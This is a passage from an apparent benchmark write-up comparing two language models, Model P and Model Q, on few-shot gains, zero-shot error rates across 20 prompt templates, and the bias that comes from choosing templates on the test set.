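| Parse failure rate, few-shot | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The examples helped Model Q more than Model P, by 6.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 9.3). Under the split described earlier, 4.3 of Model Q's 7.0 points came from more answers being readable and 2.7 from higher accuracy on readable answers. For Model P, the data are consistent with a small gain, a small loss or no effect.

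The second table covers the effect of wording, without examples:

| Zero-shot error rate over 20 templates | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 8.4% | 17.5% |
| Standard deviation, in points | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Worst template | 9.9% | 26.2% |
| Best template, chosen on the test questions | 7.2% | 11.1% |
| Best template, chosen on 500 other questions | 7.8% | 11.9% |

The last row is the fair estimate of what a user could achieve by choosing a template. The row above it shows how much lower the error rate looks when the evaluator chooses the template using the test itself. To also show how many individual answers depend on the wording, an evaluator can add Brittlebench's brittleness score.

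Model P is clearly better for someone who types questions without examples. It makes about half as many errors on average, and its scores vary much less. For a company that puts five examples in every prompt, the gap shrinks from 8.0 points to 1.4, and a lower price could easily make Model Q the better choice. Both models ran at medium reasoning, so the tables don't show how much examples help either model at other reasoning settings.
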